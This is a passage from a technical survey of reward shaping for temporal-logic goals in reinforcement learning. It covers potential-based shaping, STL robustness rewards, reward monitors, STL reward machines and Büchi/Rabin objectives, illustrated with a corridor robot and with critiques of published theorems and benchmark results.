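$D$ is zero in accepting states. The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ between two regions is the farthest that any point in either region lies from the other.

The first minimum excludes transitions that make no progress. Otherwise, the condition for staying in $q$, which the agent already meets, would have distance zero and distort the estimate. A transition is excluded if the agent already satisfies its condition and $\eta$ is the same at both ends, where $\eta(q)$ is the number of transitions on the shortest path from $q$ to an accepting state. In an automaton with a deadline, this also excludes transitions that only count elapsed time.

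In the corridor, the robot starts 3 cells from A, and A is 6 cells from B, so the potential starts at 9. Until the robot visits A, the potential equals the cell number plus 6, and afterwards it equals 6 minus the cell number. Every correct move lowers the potential by 1 and gives the robot a reward of 1. Standing still gives 0, and a move the wrong way gives −1. The robot therefore gets useful information on its first move instead of after hundreds of episodes.

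The estimate ignores walls because the automaton contains only the regions. The later distances can be too high when regions are large, although Balakrishnan and colleagues describe them as an underestimate. If A covered cells 0 to 4, its near edge would be 2 cells from B, but the Hausdorff distance would still be 6. Neither error affects the best policy if the end of the episode is handled correctly, because the cancellation works for any function of the state.

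### A gap in the invariance theorem

Balakrishnan and colleagues state that a policy with the highest shaped return also has the highest satisfaction probability. But their formula sets the potential to zero only in accepting states, so a run that fails usually ends with a positive potential. This matters for their claim because they consider episodes of limited length without a discount.

The table shows the effect on the four runs from the first section. The success reward is 6, the largest distance between two states, which is their usual choice.

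| Run | Acceptance reward only | With the published potential | With zero potential at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay there | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Go to B and stay there | 0 | −3 | 9 |
| Visit A, then B, then wait in B | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Wait at the start, then visit A and B | 6 | 15 | 15 |

The successful runs still score highest, so in this deterministic corridor the robot learns the right behaviour. It can learn the wrong behaviour when success is uncertain and some failures get closer to completing the task than others. Suppose a shuttle stands at cell 3 and the robot can board it only on its first step. The shuttle takes the robot to A and then to B in half of all episodes, and breaks down with the robot locked inside in the other half. The robot can walk instead, but a barrier in front of B stays closed in 60% of episodes, and the robot can't see whether it is open until it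 gets there.

Taking the shuttle succeeds half the time and otherwise ends at potential 9. Walking succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise ends in cell 5 at potential 1. The average returns under the published reward are

$$V'_{\text{shuttle}} = 0.5 \cdot 15 + 0.5 \cdot (9-9) = 7.5,$$

$$V'_{\text{walk}} = 0.4 \cdot 15 + 0.6 \cdot (9-1) = 10.8.$$

The robot learns to walk, although the shuttle succeeds more often. If the potential is set to zero at the end of every episode, each failure returns 9, and the averages become 12 for the shuttle and 11.4 for walking. The shuttle, which is the correct policy, again has the higher average, by the same 0.6 as under the acceptance reward.

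So the theorem as published is false in general. The 2023 paper gives no proof. The 2022 version by Balakrishnan and colleagues has a short one that relies on the result of Ng, Harada and Russell and then on the theorem about the acceptance reward, but it does not consider where episodes end. Both versions cite Grześ's paper on this point, so the omission may be an oversight in the write-up, and the code may handle episode endings correctly.

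How much harm the gap can do depends on the numbers. Let $p^*$ be the highest possible satisfaction probability, $\hat p$ that of the policy with the highest shaped return, $c$ the success reward, and $D_{\max}$ the largest potential at which a run can end. Since a failed run loses at most $D_{\max}$ through the leftover term,

$$p^* - \hat p \le (1-p^*)\,\frac{D_{\max}}{c}.$$

If some policy always succeeds, the right side is zero and the theorem holds. Raising the success reward $c$ also helps. In the shuttle example, the correct policy scores highest once $c$ exceeds 39. But $c$ is usually a single distance, while the potential adds up the distances for all remaining stages, so the bound gets weaker as tasks get longer. Setting the potential to zero at the end is simpler and always preserves the best policy.

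The goal cannot be reached from the deadline automaton's "reject" state, so the formula has no useful transition to minimise over and gives no finite value for that state. The value must therefore be set separately. If the episode ends as soon as the agent enters the state, Grześ's condition sets the value to zero.

### Counting transitions instead of distance

A simpler potential uses only the automaton. Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, build theirs from its structure. In the restatement by Balakrishnan and colleagues, it depends on the number of transitions left, $\eta(q)$:

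$$\Phi_\kappa(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \eta(q) = 0,\\[4pt] \kappa\,\dfrac{\eta(q_0)-\eta(q)}{\max \eta} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant that the designer chooses, and the maximum is taken over the states from which the goal is reachable. The agent's reward is the change in this potential. In the corridor, the robot gets $\kappa/2$ when it reaches A, $1-\kappa/2$ when it then reaches B, and nothing on any other step. A robot that moves at random reaches A far more often than it completes the task, so this is a big improvement on the acceptance reward. But within each stage, the robot still has to find its target by chance.

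With this form of the reward, the agent also keeps partial credit when an episode fails. With $\kappa = 1$, a policy that always reaches A but never B earns 0.5, while one that completes the task in 40% of episodes and makes no progress in the rest earns 0.4. A small $\kappa$ limits this problem but also weakens the guidance.

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate a potential from a reward machine by treating the machine as a small decision process. Its states are the machine's states, and its actions are the sets of labels the machine could receive. Every transition is certain, as if the agent could make any label true at will. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, then finds the best discounted return $v^*(u)$ from each machine state $u$, and the potential is $\Phi(s,u) = -v^*(u)$. The calculation needs no experience of the environment, but it works only for simple reward machines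 and ignores distances in the environment.

They explain the minus sign as a way to encourage the agent to move towards completion, but it does not appear to do this in the corridor, where a success reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$ give values of 0.9 before the visit to A, 1 after it and 0 at the end. The table compares both signs.

| Step | Reward with $\Phi = -v^*$ | Reward with $\Phi = v^*$ |
|---|---|---|
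| Any step that doesn't reach A, before A | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Reaching A | 0 | 0 |
| Any step that doesn't reach B, after A | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reaching B | 2 | 0 |

With the minus sign, the robot gets a small reward for each step on which it makes no progress, and a large reward at the end. With the plus sign, it gets a small penalty for each such step, which seems a better guide for a robot that has never reached B. The best policy is the same with either sign if the potential is zero whenever an episode ends, including at a time limit.

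### Four tests on small grids

Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the symbolic potential with the acceptance reward alone and with the potential of Lavaei and colleagues. Where they could, they also included a method by Aksaray and colleagues that stores recent history in the state, which the next section explains. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and with probability 0.1 it slipped into a neighbouring direction. All agents used tabular Q-learning.

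| Task | Grid | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 6 × 6 | Enter a corner region within 15 steps | Symbolic potential reached 100% success first |
| Patrol | 4 × 4 | Visit two cells within 5 steps of each other, for 15 steps | Transition-counting potential did poorly |
| Sequence | 25 × 25 | Visit three corner regions in order | Of the three methods tested, only the symbolic potential learned the task |
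| Branching paths | 16 × 16 with walls | Visit A, B and D, or C and D | Symbolic potential and acceptance reward did well, transition-counting potential rarely succeeded |

In the reach task, counting transitions was no better than the acceptance reward, because a single transition leads to success and the agent gets no reward before it. The history-based method came second, with unstable results. In the patrol task, it did poorly once the horizon grew by a few steps, because the number of stored histories grew too quickly. For the same reason, it could not handle the two larger grids.

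The benefit of distances is clearest in the sequence task. The transition-counting potential helped as little as the acceptance reward, but the agent learned relatively quickly with the symbolic potential.

In the branching task, the route through C takes two automaton transitions, one into C and one into D, while the other route takes three. However, walls make the route through C much longer to walk. Entering C earns a reward because it leaves only one transition, while entering A earns nothing because two still remain, the same number as at the start. The transition-counting potential therefore drew the agent towards the longer route. The acceptance reward favours neither route until one succeeds, which probably explains why it did so well here.

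The symbolic potential avoided this trap, but it can fail in a similar way. It ignores walls, so it favours the route that would be shortest on an empty map, and it is easy to design a maze in which that route is a dead end. With the right end potential, the agent would still find the best policy eventually, but it might take longer than with no shaping.

These experiments are small. Each curve comes from five training runs, with 100 test episodes for each learned policy and a 95% binomial interval. If the interval pools all 500 episodes, it probably understates the variation between training runs, because it treats the episodes as independent even though each set of 100 shares one policy. None of the tests used a neural network or continuous movement. The flaw in the theorem is unlikely to have affected the reach task, where the agent learned to succeed every time.

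### When the extra rewards speed up learning

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but not that it speeds up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose value estimates start at the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential is in effect a first guess at the value of each state, and a bad guess can slow learning.

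Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the agent's own initial estimates matter too. Suppose all estimates start at $Q_{\text{init}}$. The first time the agent tries an action (other than one that ends the episode), Q-learning raises its estimate only if the shaped reward satisfies

$$r' > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}.$$

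Ideally, only correct moves pass this test. Without a discount the threshold is zero, so of the corridor rewards 1, 0 and −1, only the 1 for a correct move passes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same potential gives the robot 1.8 for a correct first move, 0.9 for standing still and 0 for a wrong move, so standing still looks attractive at first if the estimates start at zero.

In a 25 × 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal value of each state as the potential, which should be the ideal choice. The agent converged quickly when its initial estimates were 0, though the results took a while to settle. When the initial estimates were 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

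Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except end states. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ changes the reward for each ordinary step by $b$ without changing the best policy. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 10 to the potentials changes the rewards from 1.8, 0.9 and 0 to 0.8, −0.1 and −1, so only the correct move has a positive reward.

The drawback appears at the end of the episode, where the potential has to stay at zero. If the episode ends when the robot reaches B, the reward for the step into B drops from 7 to −3. An agent with this reward may avoid the goal early in training. Müller and Kudenko warn about this and consider the shift less suitable for short episodes and for tasks where it matters which end state the agent reaches.

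They also show that, with a discount, no continuous potential gives a reward with the right sign for every small step. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot 200 cells away earns about 1 for a step in the wrong direction and about 3 for a step in the right direction. The right step still earns more, but a robot that happens to try the wrong direction first may repeat it for some time.

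### Potentials that change during training

A potential that improves with experience could take walls into account. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, were already studying how to learn the extra rewards while the agent trains. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts the theory that followed. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential may depend on time. The extra reward is then

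$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t),$$

and the sum still cancels because each value appears once with a plus and once with a minus sign. A potential that drops to zero at a time limit is a special case.

Attempts to allow arbitrary extra rewards have been less reliable. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method that converts any step reward into a potential that depends on the state, the action and time. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the best policy. Their alternative gradually reduces the extra reward to zero, so by the end of training the agent learns from the original reward alone.

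*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies shaping to intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for things like reaching unfamiliar states. These rewards depend on what the agent has seen before, so the paper lets the potential depend on any set of variables. The same leftover term appears as in Grześ, and setting the potential to zero on the last step again removes it.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose extra rewards change during training. Some methods derive these rewards from the agent's own value estimates, others from predictive models of the environment or from large pretrained models. The classic guarantee that the best policy stays the same covers rewards based on a fixed potential, and Bahrpeyma examines when such guarantees still hold in modern training systems.

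One complication is the replay buffer, which stores old steps so that the agent can learn from them again. If a step is stored with its extra reward included, that reward becomes outdated when the potential changes and may no longer cancel against the rewards for neighbouring steps. Storing only the original reward and recalculating the extra reward at each update avoids this problem. A harder problem, which Bahrpeyma lists as unresolved, is how quickly the extra rewards can change before learning becomes unstable.

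## Rewarding the degree to which a specification is satisfied

The symbolic potential in the last section uses distances to guide the robot, but a run still either satisfies the specification or doesn't. Other researchers grade how well a run satisfies it. A run that stops one cell short of the target then scores better than one that stops five cells short, and passing an obstacle at two metres scores better than passing it at ten centimetres. A program can calculate the grade from the formula, so it is an obvious candidate for a reward. However, the grade is not a sum over steps, and a policy with a high average grade may rarely satisfy the specification.

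### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, describes measurements that change over time. Its basic statements are inequalities $\mu(s) \ge 0$, such as "the distance to the wall minus one metre is at least zero", and its operators can have time limits. The formula $\mathsf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ to hold at some moment between $a$ and $b$ time units from now, and $\mathsf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ requires it to hold at every moment in that interval.

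Robustness is a signed number that measures how well a run meets the formula. Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, give the standard rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu, t) &= \mu(s_t), & \rho(\neg\varphi, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t),\\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2, t) &= \min\{\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)\}, & \rho(\mathsf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t'),\\
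& & \rho(\mathsf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t').
\end{aligned}$$

"Eventually" takes a maximum because one good moment is enough. "Always" and "and" take a minimum because the weakest part decides.

Suppose the corridor robot must reach cell 1 or lower within four steps and must not go beyond cell 4 during those steps. If $x$ is the cell number, the formula is $\mathsf{F}_{[0,4]}(x \le 1) \wedge \mathsf{G}_{[0,4]}(x \le 4)$.

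| | Cells at steps 0 to 4 | Best value of $1-x$ | Worst value of $4-x$ | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 2 | 3, 4, 3, 2, 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Run 1 succeeds by a margin of one cell, and run 2 misses its target by one cell. If every position reading were off by half a cell, neither result would change, which is why this margin is called robustness.

The minimum can also hide progress. In the original corridor task, A and then B, if the robot counts as being in A when $x \le 0.5$ and in B when $x \ge 5.5$, a successful run has a robustness of 0.5. Standing still in cell 3 gives −2.5, and so does walking to A and staying there, because the robot never gets closer to B than it was at the start. A robot that steps to cell 2 and then goes to cell 4 gets −1.5, a higher score than the robot that has finished the first half of the task. The symbolic potential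 gives the robot in A credit for all three steps.

### Memory for the grade

Like the goal of visiting A and then B, this grade depends on where the robot was earlier, so a reward based only on the current step cannot express it. Robustness also depends on a single best or worst moment, whereas a return adds up the rewards from every step. A designer could give the whole grade as a reward on the last step, but that reward would be sparse.

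In 2016, Derya Aksaray and colleagues put recent history into the state. Suppose a robot must visit A at least once in every stretch of six steps. Six consecutive positions are enough to grade each stretch, so the state contains the last six positions instead of one. The outermost "eventually" or "always" still takes a maximum or minimum over the whole run. For a maximum, they use the approximation

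$$\max_i x_i \approx \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_i e^{\beta x_i}$$

and reward each step with $e^{\beta x_i}$, which does add up. The constant $\beta$ has to be large enough. At $\beta = 1$, five steps with a robustness of 0.5 earn 8.2 in total and a single step with 1.5 earns only 4.5, so the agent prefers the run with the lower maximum. At $\beta = 3$ the totals are 22 and 90.

The stored histories quickly become too numerous, as the grid tests in the last section showed. In the corridor, the last five cells can form 421 different sequences and the last ten can form 77,923, whereas the automaton for A and then B needed only 21 pairs. When Meng and colleagues tested the history-based method on a simulated point robot moving in a plane, it succeeded in 84.1% of cases, but it did far worse with more complex robots and longer tasks. They add that the method handles at most two layers of temporal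 operators.

Anand Balakrishnan and Jyotirmoy Deshmukh (2019) instead calculated robustness over partial traces, using a window of limited length, and gave it as a reward during the run, so the agent gets information long before the end. The window must be long enough to contain what the formula describes. Any run from A to B covers at least seven cells, so a window of six positions violates "A and then B" even in a perfect run.

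Also in 2019, Kishor Jothimurugan, Rajeev Alur and Osbert Bastani proposed SPECTRL, whose specification language DiRL later adopted. SPECTRL turns a specification into a monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store numbers. For the corridor, two registers are enough however long the run is. One stores how far inside A the robot got, the other stores how far inside B it got, and the final grade is the smaller of the two numbers.

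The raw grade still arrives only when the monitor reaches a final state, so SPECTRL needs extra shaping to guide the agent. In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Omar Adalat and Francesco Belardinelli also object that the designer must supply bounds for the shaping, and that each monitor state needs its own part of the policy network, which could become a problem for long tasks.

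### High average robustness with frequent failures

Suppose one policy meets the specification in 90% of runs, by a margin of 0.1, and misses by 0.1 in the rest. Another meets it in only 30% of runs, but by a margin of 2, and also misses by 0.1 otherwise. Their average robustness is

$$0.9 \cdot 0.1 + 0.1 \cdot (-0.1) = 0.08, \qquad 0.3 \cdot 2 + 0.7 \cdot (-0.1) = 0.53 .$$

An agent that maximises average robustness therefore chooses the policy that fails in 70% of runs. Average robustness and satisfaction probability are a hackable pair, in Skalse and colleagues' terms. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) rejects average robustness as an objective and uses it only as an extra measure when evaluating policies.

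Capping every run's grade between −0.1 and 0.1 changes the averages to 0.08 and −0.04, so the reliable policy scores higher. But the cap also removes any incentive to leave a wider margin, and the reliable policy's margin of 0.1 gives little protection if the real robot's sensors are off by 0.2. A designer who knows roughly how large the errors are can instead require $\mu(s) \ge 0.2$ in the formula and maximise the probability of satisfying it.

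Differences in units also cause problems. In a balancing task where a pole may tilt by up to 0.209 radians, the angle's margin never exceeds 0.209, while the margin for the cart's position may be a metre or more. When both conditions hold, the minimum of the two margins mostly reflects the angle, so the agent has little reason to improve the cart's position.

### Monitors with graded labels

Adalat and Belardinelli avoid the problem of units by giving every label a value between 0 and 1. For a cart that has to balance a pole and move to a goal, the labels are

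$$\text{balanced} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{0.209 - |\text{angle}|}{0.209}\right), \qquad \text{reach goal} = \frac{\text{current position}}{\text{goal position}},$$

with the second set to 0 unless the cart has moved towards the goal. Negation turns a value $v$ into $1-v$, and the other operators use minima and maxima as before.

Their quantitative reward monitor updates its registers after every step and gives a reward equal to the formula's current grade times a weight. The designer can combine several weighted formulas. If the agent violates a formula that expresses a safety rule, the monitor gives a fixed reward, zero or negative, for the rest of the episode, whatever else the agent achieves. The number of monitor states grows in proportion to the length of the formula, while the automata in the earlier section could grow exponentially or worse.

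The published construction scores ordered goals incorrectly. For "$a$ and later $b$", the update rule combines the current value of $a$ with the highest value of $b$ so far. If the robot visits A and then B, one value is zero at every step, so the run scores 0. If it visits B and then A, the run scores 1. Combining the highest value of $a$ so far with the current value of $b$ would fix this. The definition of the product process also leaves the register values out of the agent's state, although the reward depends on them. The code may handle both points correctly. None of the test environments has an ordered goal.

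The experiments compare three rewards in twelve environments: the hand-written reward, a yes-or-no monitor and the graded monitor. Adalat and Belardinelli compared them by task completion, a score between 0 and 1 that they defined for each environment. They calculated it at the end of each episode and did not show it to the agent. For the cart, this score is the average of the two labels above.

| Environment | Hand-written (%) | Yes-or-no monitor (%) | Graded monitor (%) |
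|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | **99.1** | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | **44.7** | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | **42.3** |
| Pendulum | **74.4** | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | **62.2** | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | **85.3** | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | **71.2** | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | **16.8** | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | **57.5** | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Island Navigation | **96.8** | 76.4 | 76.7 |
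| Conveyor Belt | **61.0** | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | **53.2** |

The percentages are averages over 10 or 500 training runs and, as Adalat and Belardinelli describe it, over every episode of training. They therefore depend on both how fast an agent learns and how well it does in the end. An agent that learns late gets a low percentage even if its final policy is perfect.

The graded monitor beat the yes-or-no monitor in eleven of the twelve environments, but the median difference across all twelve is only 2.3 percentage points. The difference is above ten points only on Pendulum and on Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link pendulum up to a target height. On Acrobot, the graded specification also gave the goal five times the weight it had in the yes-or-no specification and added a reward for upward speed, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 4.8% to 94.8% comes from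 grading.

On Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid, the yes-or-no monitor scored 3.2 points higher than the graded monitor, far outside the confidence intervals of ±0.1. This contradicts Adalat and Belardinelli's claim that a graded monitor should always do at least as well. Both monitors used the same yes-or-no labels, so grading can't explain the gap. It must come from some other difference in how the two monitors reward the agent, which may have affected results in the other environments too.

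The hand-written reward came first in nine of the twelve environments, by 20 points on Island Navigation and 32 on Conveyor Belt. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that hand-written rewards, unlike their labels, sometimes use information the agent can't observe. They also found that simple distances are poor labels on small grids, because they ignore obstacles and lead the agent into dead ends. Someone still has to find a number that measures progress well, which is much the same work as writing a dense reward by hand.

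### Clocks and a memory list

In August 2026, Bozkurt and colleagues proposed reward machines for STL, which reward progress in an automaton instead of robustness. Unlike ordinary reward machines, they track deadlines. For example, a robot might have to reach a region and return within one time unit whenever it later leaves. Each departure sets its own deadline, so the machine needs more than a single marker for the current stage of the task.

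The method translates the formula into an alternating timed automaton, which can split into copies. When the robot leaves the region, one copy keeps checking for later departures, and another starts a clock and checks for the robot's return. All copies have to succeed. Where the formula offers a choice, the agent picks a branch as an extra action. The agent's state includes a memory list with one entry for each clock. Each entry records the clock's reading and the share of the total weight at each location in the automaton. The reward on each step is a constant $r$ times the share of the weight in accepting locations.

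The machine builds robustness into the predicates by treating each measurement as slightly noisy, so a robot just inside the region counts as only partly inside. In the paper's worked example, the region runs from 3 to 5, the constant $r$ is 0.1, and a robot at 3.1 counts as 60% inside. The machine splits the 40% outside equally, continuing to watch with one half and starting a clock for the other. In the table, every weight column except the first holds the shares that a clock is timing or has timed.

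| Position | Time since last reading | Weight: watching | Weight: waiting for return | Weight: returned in time | Weight: too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At the first reading, the robot has not yet reached the region, but the agent has already chosen the branch that checks for departures. From the second reading on, the robot is never outside the region, but it still permanently loses a tenth of the weight because it stayed close to the edge for too long. An agent has to stay well inside the region to earn the full reward.

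Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy whose expected return is 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. The return is 1 only if all the weight is in accepting places at every step, which means every copy of the automaton succeeds. The theorem uses a special scheme of rewards and discounts (see "Rewards for tasks that never end").

The guarantee works in one direction only, and its condition is strict. A task such as "reach the target" has no accepting place until the robot arrives, so even a perfect policy has a return slightly below 1, and the theorem doesn't apply. Returns below 1 can also rank policies wrongly. Suppose a formula joins two requirements with "and", and each gets half the weight. A policy that always meets one requirement and never the other has a return of about 0.5. A policy that meets both in 40% of runs and neither in the rest has a return of about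 0.4, although only this policy ever satisfies the formula.

The memory list also limits the method. Real-valued clocks can require any number of entries, so Bozkurt and colleagues cap the list, at 50 entries in the experiments, and treat the weight of any further entry as lost. This is conservative, but a formula with many simultaneous deadlines could fill the list.

They tested the method in five simulated environments, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In each, the agent controlled one position, which had to rise above 3 and then fall below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. In a harder version, the position also had to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after each visit to a target. They compared the method with agents that saw the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and with one that used a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. On every step, these agents were rewarded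 with the robustness of the run so far.

On the easier task, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the alternatives everywhere except in Fetch, a robot-arm environment, where they were competitive. On the harder task, the alternatives did much worse than before, while the reward machines stayed at or near the best possible rate. A version with ordinary yes-or-no predicates satisfied the formulas about as often as the full version, but usually with smaller margins. So the noisy predicates mainly widened the margins, and the automaton seems to account for the success rate.

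Bozkurt and colleagues used five training runs for each result and report the comparison only as learning curves. They smoothed the curves with a filter that takes the highest value in a window before averaging, which makes unstable policies look better than they are. They used an ordinary discount of 0.99 throughout instead of the scheme in the theorem. The biggest limitation is that the alternatives differed in both memory and reward, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference made them perform worse.

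### Schedules, event formulas and tubes

Experiments by Meng and colleagues do separate memory from reward. A formula such as $\mathsf{F}_{[0,160]}A \wedge \mathsf{F}_{[0,160]}B$ does not specify exactly when to visit A and B. Their algorithm, TGPO, picks definite times, such as A at 35 and B at 120, which turns the formula into a schedule of goals. A single policy takes the schedule as an input and learns to follow it. To find good schedules, TGPO uses a critic network to predict each schedule's return and searches more often among those with high predictions.

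The agent's state includes the time, the current goal and a record of any violations. Its reward combines the distance to the current goal, bonuses for progress and success, a penalty for violations, and the robustness of the complete run at the end. With the point robot and ten formulas, they removed parts of this design:

| Memory | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Time and progress | Robustness only | 11.7% |
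| Time and progress | Robustness and violation penalty | 46.9% |
| Time and progress | Robustness, violation penalty and distance | 84.6% |
| None | Robustness, violation penalty and distance | 11.4% |
| Full method | All terms | 89.0% |

Agents learned little from robustness alone, even with good memory, or from an informative reward without memory. The differences in memory and reward therefore likely both contributed to the results of Bozkurt and colleagues.

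In the main comparison, TGPO succeeded in 86.5% of cases with a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% with a four-legged robot, where most of the alternatives stayed below 10%. The test favoured the alternatives by counting the best of their ten attempts per starting state, while TGPO had only one attempt. But TGPO doesn't handle "or" or "always eventually", and Meng and colleagues tested it with at most five time values to choose. They set the weights of the reward terms by hand and don't guarantee that the best policy for the reward is also the best for the formula.

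*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas to trigger the transitions of a reward machine, but the designer still chooses the rewards. The final robustness is unknown during a run, so their software calculates the interval it must lie in. If the lower end is above zero, the run will satisfy the formula whatever happens next, and the machine can make the transition. Any STL formula can serve as a trigger, but they recommend formulas that cover short periods, since the interval for a formula that covers a long period is not very informative until late in the run.

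In one test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door on a 12 × 12 grid. With the same learning algorithm, the average reward was 0.979 using the specification-based reward and 0.197 using the original reward. Each figure comes from five training runs, and the spread suggests that one of the five runs with the original reward succeeded. The original reward gave nothing for picking up the key, so the comparison mainly shows the value of rewarding that first stage. On a 7 × 7 grid, the two methods scored the same.

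The problem of the robot parked in A also appeared in another of their tests. A cart with a pole had to visit region A and then stay in region B, with a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some agents went to A and stayed there, collecting 2 per step and finishing with about 800 points. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then wrote a formula that describes being stuck, $\mathsf{F}_{[100,200]}\mathsf{G}_{[0,300]}(x<0)$, and ended the episode whenever it became true. With this rule, all ten training runs reached about 3,000 points. STL helped the designers describe a failure they had already seen, but they needed it because they had written the step rewards by hand.

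A method from September 2026 avoids calculating robustness during training. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first construct a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that any trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. For a tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $R(t)$, the reward is

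$$r_t = k\,\big(R(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t) \rVert\big),$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. It is positive inside the tube, negative outside, and highest at the centre. The agent needs to know only its state and the time, because the tube already encodes the order and the deadlines. The approach is meant to cover all of STL, including "or", since the tube simply follows one of the permitted routes. Jagabathula and colleagues apply it to a two-wheeled robot, a cart with a pole and a spacecraft.

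They prove that a run satisfies the formula if it stays in the tube, but not that the policy with the highest return stays in the tube. Take a tube of radius 1 and a run of ten steps, with $k=1$ and no discount. A robot that is always 0.5 from the centre stays inside and earns 5. One that follows the centre exactly for nine steps but is 2 away on the other earns 8, even though it left the tube and may have hit the obstacle that the tube was built to avoid. Leaving the tube gains nothing for a robot that can follow the centre all the way. The danger arises when the robot can't turn or accelerate quickly enough to follow the tube everywhere, and the method is designed for robots with such limits.

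## Rewards for tasks that never end

A security robot that should patrol A and B forever and never enter C has no last step on which anyone could check the result. In temporal logic, the goal is

$$\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}A \,\wedge\, \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}B \,\wedge\, \mathsf{G}\neg C .$$

The robot fails as soon as it enters C, but no finite run can prove that it has succeeded, because it may patrol perfectly for a year and then stop the next day.

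### Büchi and Rabin acceptance

An endless run has no final state, so the automaton needs another rule for acceptance. Under the Büchi condition, it accepts a run that visits some accepting state infinitely often. The automaton for the patrol needs four states. It waits for A, then for B, then passes through the accepting state and waits for A again. A visit to C sends it to a trap state that it never leaves. In the corridor, which has no C, a robot that walks back and forth reaches the accepting state once every 12 steps.

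Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express some goals, such as $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}A$, "eventually go to A and stay there". Deterministic Rabin automata can express this goal, along with everything else in linear temporal logic (LTL) and the slightly larger class of ω-regular goals. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs, each with a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run makes bad transitions only finitely often and good ones infinitely often. $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}A$ needs only one pair, in which steps outside A are bad and steps in A are good.

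### A reward that leads to the wrong policy

In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues turned Rabin pairs into rewards on the product process. For a chosen pair, the agent loses a fixed amount on each bad transition and gains a fixed amount on each good one. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the goal with certainty, then so does the policy with the highest return, given a suitable pair, a large enough penalty and a discount close enough to 1. Hahn, Perez and colleagues disproved this in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with a counterexample on a four-cell grid.

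The cells form a square. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are good, and the opposite corner is bad. The goal is to reach either good cell and stay there forever without entering the bad one. The agent can rest or go, and going moves it along its row with probability $p$ and along its column otherwise. A policy that goes once and then rests always succeeds.

But the automaton has a separate pair for each good cell, and the reward uses only one pair. An agent rewarded for settling in the first good cell has no reason to rest in the second. It moves on from there, either back to the start or into the bad cell. Its probability $x$ of reaching the first good cell satisfies

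$$x = p + (1-p)^2 x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1}{2-p} .$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is two thirds, so the agent fails in a third of runs. The other pair gives $1/(1+p)$, which is also two thirds.

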